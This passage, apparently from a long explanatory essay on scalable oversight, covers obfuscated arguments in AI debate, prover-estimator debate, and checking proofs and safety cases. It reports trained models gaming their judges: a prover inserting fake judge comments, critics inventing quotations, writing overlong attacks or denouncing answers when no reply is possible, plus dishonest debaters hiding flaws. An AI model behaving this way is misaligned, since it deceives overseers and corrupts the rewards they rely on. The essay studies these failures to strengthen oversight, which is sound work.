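Compare an obfuscated argument with a long honest one that a dishonest opponent attacks:

| | Long honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | True | False |
| What the defender says | A flaw is very unlikely | A flaw is very unlikely |
| What the opponent says | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |
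| What the judge finds in a random leaf | A true claim | Almost always a true claim |

If the judge accepts every argument that the opponent can't refute, the procedure is unsound, because it accepts obfuscated arguments. If the judge rejects every long argument that the opponent says must contain a flaw, the procedure is incomplete, because a liar can say this about any long honest argument.

Honest arguments can share the other clues a judge might look for. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can ruin them, but the same is true of many honest arguments once the debater has explained everything to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims before it was half complete. The largest disagreement about any leaf was between answers of 96% and about 100%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to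 be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Obfuscated arguments also differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. But honest experts often can't present their own reasoning either, because part of it is intuition. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that working with energy will be simpler than working with forces, without being able to prove it to a judge. Barnes told Filan that an unnecessarily complicated argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like.

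One reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The honest debater would have to show that its opponent could have found a flaw if there were one. That claim might not be true, and even if it is, the honest debater may know it only from long experience, which is again hard to put into an argument a judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. The argument might be short enough to check thoroughly, or it might be robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are. If a false conclusion required at least 10% of 1,024 leaves to be false, checking 20 at random would find a false one about 88% of the time. Later protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) rely on similar robustness.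 Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or this robust.

The logic example proves that obfuscated arguments exist, but the evidence that they are common is weaker. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that liars can produce them at will. The researchers had written some and thought they would work after looking them over, but hadn't systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. But an AI system that has trained on thousands of debates may be better at this strategy than people are.

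Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in the story debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), though the paper notes that its dishonest debaters may have failed to discover the strongest strategies. Honest debaters could also often settle a point by quoting the story, and judges could ask questions. The physics debaters had no such text to quote. Obfuscation is probably a bigger threat when nobody can look up the disputed fact.

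### The same problem without a liar

Iterated amplification has no opponent, but it can fail in much the same way. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked about this and was told that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor other than itself. They divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges and ask the model whether each range contains it. The model can't find the factor, and each range seems equally likely to contain it, so its best answer is "no" every time, which is right for 1,023 of the ranges. The person combines the answers correctly and wrongly concludes that RSA-2048 is prime.

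The split is valid and the model answers 99.9% of the leaves correctly, but the conclusion is false. The model could have answered the original question correctly by running the quick test. Training it on the combined answer would teach it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Asking the model how confident it is would help in this case, because the person could see that the model was guessing and that its small doubts added up to a certainty that one answer was wrong. But a model may also be slightly unsure about hundreds of leaves in a good split, and the person may not know whether those doubts reflect a real error. The reply to the reader made the same point about whole trees. People can't always tell whether a tree reached the wrong answer through such a split or the right answer through a good one unless they unpack the entire tree, and the main reason for using amplification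 is to avoid that work.

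## Can debate rules make a bad split unprofitable?

A liar who uses an obfuscated argument writes out only the part under attack, so the flaw can stay in a part that nobody has written out. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues blocked this strategy with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which one debater has to write out the whole argument.

### Writing out every step

Both debaters receive a procedure for answering the question, written in ordinary language. The debate then goes as follows:

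1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step, with whatever a person would need to check it.
2. Bob reads all of it. If he finds a mistake, he names one step.
3. The judge checks only that step and takes the earlier steps it relies on as written. If Bob names nothing, Alice's result stands.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure is to search for studies, drop any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam scores after at least six weeks, and pool their results. Alice drops one trial as flawed. People may disagree, so she also has to state how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes her figure, human raters look at that one trial, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

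Bob can always find a mistake if there is one, because every step is written out and small enough to check. This holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power and he doesn't. A liar who wanted to show that RSA-2048 has no prime factors by going through ranges of numbers would now have to write a line for each of roughly 10³⁰⁸ candidates.

But an honest Alice also has to write out her whole argument. If she is defending a large change to a program, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection in advance. An expert who relies on intuition can't do this. So the method covers only work that a very patient person could have checked by reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave harder work as an open problem.

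The number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the result is to human opinion. If the chance of a "yes" to every human question shifts by at most *x*, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by at most *Kx*. For *K* = 1, the protocol's constants require about 20 million answers about the disputed step. A practical version would surely use far fewer, but when a single error is enough to spoil the result, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then doesn't reduce the human work.

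### Betting against an estimate

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten again. They corrected the rules and the main theorem in July 2026, and the rules below follow the corrected version. Alice is the prover, who splits claims, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
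2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on one another.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule combines the labels into a verdict on the current claim.
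6. Alice gains or loses points depending on how the verdict compares with Bob's earlier probability. She then picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer then serves as the verdict. Let *p* be Bob's probability for the current claim and *v* the verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Let *a* be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In each round she receives

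*r*ᵏ × *a* × (*v* − *p*)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here *r* is a number below 1, and *k* counts down to 0 in the last round, so the stakes grow as the debate goes on. The reward in step 2 is the smallest. It is worth *r*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim.

In earlier debates the opponent had to choose where to look for the flaw, but now Alice chooses and Bob only has to be honest about how unsure he is. Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them.

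She then picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 of the stake, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can't profit by betting that 90% is too high either, because in an obfuscated argument she knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has suitable estimates for any strategy of Alice's, starting from estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could profit on average by betting against the estimates, they shift the estimates in the direction of her bet. After a limited number of corrections, no profitable bet remains. Bob's resulting strategy needs little more computing power than Alice's, as long as each split has only a few subclaims. Going from 10 subclaims to 20 multiplies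 the proof's upper bound on Bob's computation by about two billion.

Nobody can carry out these corrections, because each one requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that good estimates exist, but training would still have to find them.

### A stable split and a fragile one

Bob could also be the liar. When Alice defends a true claim, he can call it unlikely and then spread his error over so many subclaims that no single estimate looks wrong. Whether this strategy works depends on how sensitive the split is.

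Take the correct answers to all the subclaims, and replace them with random answers, each of which has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The errors may occur together in any pattern. The split is *ρ-stable* if, for every *ε* and every such pattern,

probability that the combined answer is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

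Two arguments for a true claim can differ in stability even when everything in both is true and each splits the claim into ten subclaims and each subclaim into ten leaves. In the stable argument, a claim holds if at least six of its ten parts hold, so five parts would have to fail to overturn it. If each part fails with probability *ε*, the average number of failures is 10*ε*, so the probability that five or more fail is at most 2*ε*, and *ρ* is 2. In the fragile argument, all ten parts must hold, so a single failure overturns the claim, and *ρ* is 10.

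Bob falsely gives the main claim a probability of only 20%. He then chooses the highest estimates for the parts that still fit what he has said:

| | Six of ten parts must hold | All ten parts must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimate for the main claim | 20% | 20% |
| His estimate for each subclaim | 60% | 92% |
| His estimate for each leaf | 80% | 99.2% |
| His error when a person confirms a leaf | 20 points | 0.8 points |

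In the fragile argument, lowering the probability of every leaf from 100% to 99.2% can turn a certain conclusion into a probably false one. A judge who looks at one leaf will hardly notice that Bob is wrong.

The rules set *r* to 1/*ρ*. With *ρ* = 2 and two levels of splitting, the stakes are 1/8 at the start, then 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. If Bob is honest, Alice gets 0.125 points. If he lies about the stable argument, she gets an average of 0.025 at the start and 0.2 at the leaf, for a total of 0.225. Bob could return to the truth sooner by giving every subclaim 100%, but Alice would then get (1 − 0.2)/4, which is also 0.2. Wherever he stops lying, he ends up 0.1 points worse off than if he had been honest throughout.

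With the fragile argument, Alice gets 0.025 at the start and 0.008 at the leaf. By lying, Bob has cut her total reward from 0.125 to 0.033, even though everything she said was true.

The developers could prevent this by setting *ρ* to 10. Bob would then score worse by lying than by being honest, but an honest Alice would earn only 0.001 points, a signal that random variation could easily hide. In general, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with *ρ*ᵈ. For the fragile argument that is about 100, the same as the number of leaves, so the protocol does no better than picking leaves at random.

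Mathematical proofs are usually fragile because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

If Alice can split claims stably and answer every subclaim correctly, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If she answers only 60% of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 60% of that amount. Developers can therefore tell from her average payoff whether training has worked. These guarantees apply to averages over many questions, so they don't show that any particular answer is right.

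### What if the split is invalid?

The theorem assumes that every split is valid, so it offers no protection against a missing subclaim.

Suppose Alice defends the two-drug treatment plan, and the rule approves a plan if each drug is safe at its dose. Bob knows that the drugs interact, so he truthfully gives the plan a 0% chance of being safe and each drug a 100% chance. Alice bets that 0% is too low. The rule combines Bob's estimates for the two drugs into the verdict "safe", so Alice collects the full stake and Bob loses points for telling the truth.

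An extra question like the one Barnes and Christiano added would let Bob object, but only if the rules require it. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a less formal description by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a judge decides in each round whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims fit his estimate for the claim. A judge who forgot about drug interactions would side with Alice. The payoffs can make a split with hard subclaims unprofitable, but they don't penalise an invalid split.

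Even with valid splits, the guarantee for honest answers holds only if true claims have stable arguments, Alice can find those arguments and answer their subclaims, and people judge the leaves well. The protocol can't check any of these conditions.

If each claim had many independent pieces of evidence, letting the majority decide would be enough to build a stable argument. But the protocol doesn't test whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines this weakness.

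One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if people consistently find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. Irving replied that such a bias could spoil the result even if people examined every branch of the tree, and that better protocols might withstand some kinds of bias. He also confirmed that Bob needs to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may know where a flaw is when Bob doesn't, and can then win bets against him.

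### Does obfuscation still matter?

Soundness in prover-estimator debate doesn't require stability. However a dishonest Alice splits a claim, Bob can keep her winnings close to zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving conclude that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

In a comment on their post, Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's physics debates, praised the mathematics. But she didn't think the result should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, and she found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading.

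The researcher Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the work should still be news to most people who know about the problem. Or she might have thought that a proof that Bob has a good strategy was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

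Irving said he agreed with her initial comment, and the two sides differ mainly on how much progress the protocol represents. The protocol improves on ignoring every suspicious argument, because an honest debater can still earn a reward for a long argument if it is stable. But the honest arguments in OpenAI's physics debates were probably fragile, since judges often had to be almost certain of a claim.

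Barnes sees two possible ways around the problem. Obfuscation may be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because a short, stable argument can support most of what debaters know. She concedes that the honest side in her own experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters could tell which branch contains a flaw, which would let judges trust some long and fragile arguments too.

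Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a certain theorem, and they can see the proof but the judge can't. The dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

Barnes also objected that the definition of stability in the first version was very strict, since it excluded any argument in which errors can add up. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but with a larger *ρ* and a weaker reward for honesty.

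A failure of completeness can still do harm. If the protocol can't reward true answers to an important kind of question, developers will be tempted to train on those questions with a less careful method.

### Debate without a tree of subclaims

All these protocols assume that a suitable tree of subclaims supports each true answer. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski tries to justify debate without this assumption. He calls an explanation of what is wrong with a proposal a *defeater*. A bad defeater is itself a flawed argument, so he assumes that it has a defeater too.

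In his game, one AI makes a proposal and the two sides then take turns to object or concede. After each turn there is some chance that the debate ends. The judge assesses each objection on its merits, as if nobody would answer it. A convincing objection earns one point and costs the other side two, while conceding costs nothing. In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found:

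| Turn | What the AI says | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Second AI | You may have to move somewhere that bans pets, so take doughnuts to work instead | −2 | +1 |
| First AI | A friend would take the kitten, and your colleagues avoid doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
| Second AI | Concedes | 0 | 0 |

With the treatment plan, nobody would need a complete list of what makes a plan safe.

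The two-point penalty is supposed to make liars give up. Suppose a debater answers a fair objection with a lie that convinces the judge, which earns one point. An honest opponent will expose the lie unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability *p*. With a one-point penalty for exposure, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, so the debater would always gain a little by lying. With a two-point penalty, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half.

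The game is no longer zero-sum, which has drawbacks. Vojtech Kovarik, who analysed debate in a similar way, warned that any departure from full opposition may give debaters a reason not to point out each other's flaws. In Demski's game, a debater who suspects the opponent will keep inventing convincing lies does best to concede early, even when it is right. Honest debaters also concede quickly, so a short debate doesn't show whether the debaters were honest, and it provides little practice at exposing lies.

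Demski later conceded that if a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest debaters from dishonest ones, however the debate is scored. He withdrew most of his case for the two-point penalty, though he still thought the penalty might be enough if such replies were hard to find during training.

A commenter also argued that the tree of subclaims comes back in another form. The judge can accept a proposal by asking "What is the best objection to this?", then "What is the best objection to that objection?", and so on. This is a split, and it works if the judge can trust the debaters to have found the best objections. An obfuscated argument also has a defeater, the false step, but neither debater can find it. So even if defeaters exist, as Demski assumes, the debaters may not raise them.

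### What happens when models train on debates?

Proofs about ideal players don't show that training will produce such players. In 2025 Buhl, Pfau and others sketched a *safety case* based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see prover-estimator debate as contributing to the theoretical side of such a case and say that many gaps remain. Buhl, Pfau and others proposed training a language model through debates that satisfy the theory's conditions, but they didn't try it.

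Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it with small Llama models, mostly one with a billion parameters. The questions were about long stories, and larger models judged in place of a human. The theory assumes that Bob always has a good answer to Alice's current strategy, so Guan and Hou updated Bob (the estimator) in every round of training and Alice (the prover) only in every fifth.

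The estimator was right about 60% of the time throughout training, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate afterwards, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory, but they argue that the problem lies in how models learn, not just in the size of these models. Their experiment can't really separate these two explanations. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but the debates stayed shallow, and nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent splits. The results are fair evidence that a weak model won't learn to split well from payoffs alone, but not much evidence of what a leading model would do. Guan and Hou also didn't test resistance to obfuscated arguments.

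The more successful experiments use simpler debates without any splitting. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker Gemini model then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, and its verdicts were the only reward. The team knew the true answers but used them just to measure progress, except in one comparison:

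| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism as well | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. This gain was only two percentage points, but it lasted. Without Bob, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. With Bob, she didn't learn to do this, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

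But Bob learned to hack the judge too. With no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, which may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. The prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference by the end of training because only winning earned a reward.

They also tested a judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and improved her accuracy, although her replies became aggressive too.

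Another team reported a similar pattern in July 2026 after training a model to propose and criticise answers to mathematics problems, with a much weaker model as the judge. The proposals became more accurate than with no critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the proposal at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The report covers a single set of training runs, and the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which may partly explain why their judge remained more reliable.

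It isn't settled whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Favouring the critic's most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a fixed critic gave results similar to, or worse than, having no critic. The findings may differ because a model in real training has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas picking the best of a few dozen answers exploits those weaknesses much less. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems for its main results, too few to detect a small benefit from favouring better criticisms.

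Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats a single adviser only when the judge's ability is above a certain level.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they think it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as his attacks improve that answer. People write the rules, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong, rather than judging the answers directly. In this experiment, the team could tell that Bob needed a word limit because it had the true answers and saw accuracy collapse without the limit. For tasks with no known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing the rules against a more capable model's verdicts instead. Those verdicts may be wrong, and the people auditing the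 debate might not be able to tell.

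## Can the split itself be checked by small, local judgments?

Defenders of splitting have a strong argument that nobody has to trust whoever chooses the subquestions if someone checks every split. At each split, a checker looks at the question, the subquestions and their answers, and decides whether those answers imply the answer to the question. This is a local judgment, like answering a leaf, because the checker doesn't need to see the rest of the tree.

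For the treatment plan, the checker would see "Drug A is safe at this dose", "Drug B is safe at this dose" and "Therefore the plan is safe". A competent pharmacologist should reject this step, and the splitter then has to add a question about how the drugs interact or drop the argument.

If every leaf answer is correct and every checker judges correctly, the final answer must be correct. The proof works up from the bottom of the tree. A question that divides only into leaves has a correct answer because correct leaf answers imply it, and the same is then true at each level above. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific research, proves this for any finite network of subtasks in which one check has accepted each leaf and another has accepted each combination.

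The proof assumes nothing about the splitter, so its conclusion holds even if a liar, a careless model or a program that splits questions at random produced the tree. A bad splitter can waste people's time and keep right answers from being accepted, which reduces completeness, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted, so soundness is preserved.

The checkers also don't have to judge whether a split is promising, which can be much harder than judging whether it is valid. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this for a puzzle about setting switches one at a time to turn on a circuit. Anyone can test a complete setting by trying it. But when only some switches are set, deciding whether the rest can still turn the circuit on is about as hard as solving the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

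### The price in rejected answers

Real checkers make mistakes, and the main effect of a larger tree is that right answers are rejected more often. A wrong conclusion always rests on at least one false leaf or invalid split, so it gets through only if a checker misses that flaw, and adding checks elsewhere in the tree doesn't make a miss more likely. But a right answer has to pass every check. If each checker independently rejects 1% of good steps, a correct argument with 100 steps passes only 37% of the time.

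*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares dividing a reviewer's fixed effort among many local checks with using it all on a single check of the whole claim. A true claim has to pass every local check, so each one may need to be more reliable than the single check, even though it gets less effort.

If a second person reviews each rejected step, fewer good steps are rejected, but more flawed ones get through. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, they both reject a good step only 0.01% of the time, and the 100-step argument passes 99% of the time. But if each checker misses 5% of flaws, almost 10% of flawed steps now get through. Letting the splitter submit new splits until one passes is riskier still. If a checker approves one bad split in a hundred, a liar who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

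Requiring that a checker never accept a wrong step can also make it reject many good ones, as *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows for models that learn to check reasoning. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 candidate checkers, one of which is always right. If the learner follows the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far, each mistake it makes eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only if all the remaining candidates accept it. Each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, and in the worst case the learner rejects 1,023 good steps before it finds the right checker.

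Ought's judges made this kind of check on short arguments about film reviews and often overlooked missing evidence. The extra question in Barnes and Christiano's debates is another version of the check, in which an opponent has a reason to find the gap.

In some subjects a program can check the split. The chain rule, for example, splits the problem of differentiating sin(*x*²) into differentiating sin *u* and *x*² separately, then multiplying the results. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) describes programs that confirm, among other things, that each subproblem in a calculus exercise is easier than the original and relevant to it. When splits came from rules of thumb without such checks, 21.6% failed.

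### A proof of 17 million lines

Local checks work best in machine-checked mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, the user splits a theorem into lemmas, and those into smaller ones, until each step follows from a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the user leaves out a lemma, the step that needs it fails the check.

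Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how tightly spheres can be packed, took people 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It had 17 million lines of Lean, and reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the following day, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*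 (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof.

The communities used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't word it to suit the proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got identical files.
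3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contained the statement from Mathlib, and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 modules and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an additional one would have been a leaf that nobody had checked.

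This is very strong evidence for the defenders' reply. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so finding the right lemmas was clearly hard. Yet once Alpöge and Claude had found them, other people could verify the proof without following it or trusting either of them.

### What people still have to trust

People still have to trust the checking program, the definitions and the statement at the top.

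The checking program can have bugs. According to Lean's reference manual (Lean, 2026), an update in July 2026 fixed a flaw that let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. Another checker, nanoda, didn't have this flaw but had another, and a researcher showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Running two checkers therefore offers less protection than it seems to when someone is trying to get a false proof accepted.

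*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a better defence, a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. The communities ran it on the Riemann proof. Breitner notes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Since the same few checkers serve every proof, people can examine them very carefully.

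People have to check the definitions and the top statement separately for each theorem. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Buzzard's example, someone writes this in Lean but forgets that Lean's natural numbers include zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody will be able to prove the statement.

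A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose the author accidentally requires *n* to be at least 3 and also less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true and has a very short proof. The kernel would correctly accept every step, but the result would have no bearing on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He writes that Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

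Sometimes the theorem at the top is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper, on a problem open since 1960, the code proves one of the corollaries instead.

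So even in mathematics, people still have to make one global judgment about whether the formal statement captures what they wanted to know. Experts made that judgment about the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof.

Most questions people want AI to help with have no formal statement, and the arguments about them don't divide neatly into tiny steps. *Graph of Verification* (2025) describes checking a model's reasoning piece by piece. A model can't reliably separate informal reasoning into its smallest steps and the premises each one needs, so the paper recommends checking larger blocks with more of the surrounding text, which makes the checks less local.

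### "These are all the hazards"

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something close to the defenders' reply for engineers' safety cases. They want the subclaims at every step to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. When the subclaims alone are not enough, the engineers add a *side-claim* that supplies what is missing.

They give the example of a claim that a company tests its software soundly, which divides into three subclaims:

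- The method for judging the test results is sound.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The software under test is the software that people will actually use.

These don't guarantee the claim, because something else could be wrong with the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby add the side-claim that nothing else threatens the tests' soundness. This makes the step valid, and a checker who knows nothing about software can approve it. But somebody has to justify the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say this takes evidence similar to a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for everything that could go wrong. For early drafts, they suggest a side-claim labelled "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

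Writing down the side-claims that a split depends on helps reviewers find gaps in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) consider a claim that a developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency procedure. If these activities take two, three and two days, the claim follows only if each starts as soon as the last one ends. A reviewer who sees this side-claim written down may well ask what happens at weekends. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that this approach can still miss circular arguments and terms that change their meaning.

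A person can check whether there are delays by looking at three activities, but the side-claim "These are all the hazards" concerns everything that isn't on the list. Someone can refute it by naming one missing hazard, which others can then check without understanding the whole system. To confirm it, they would have to consider every way the system could fail.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what such a check can involve. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. One premise was that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation. This premise is a completeness claim, since it means that every route to severe harm requires both.

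To test it, six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, built their own model of the system and their own list of ways it could cause harm. They also found historical counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither event involved stealth. Only one counterexample is needed, and although the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, the CrowdStrike outage probably cost more than that in Britain alone.

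Anyone can follow the CrowdStrike example in a minute, but the reviewers had to understand how an AI model might cause harm inside a large company before they knew what to look for.

### Where does the checking stop?

If a side-claim is hard to judge, the splitter could split it too. Suppose the side-claim is that only the doses and the interaction could make the treatment plan dangerous. The splitter might divide this into "The patient has no relevant allergy", "The patient has no illness that the drugs would worsen" and "Nothing else could make the plan dangerous". The last part is another completeness claim. The splitter could instead argue that checking the plan against the hospital's checklist revealed no other dangers, but then somebody has to judge whether the checklist covers every possible danger.

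This regress can go on forever, because each argument that a list is complete depends on another list, or on a person or method that somebody trusts to have found everything. Lean avoids it because every step reduces to a small set of fixed rules. For the treatment plan, the regress ends only when somebody accepts a completeness claim without further proof.

Logic can make some lists complete automatically. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, and divides this allowance as follows:

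| Type of harm | Maximum chance |
|---|---|
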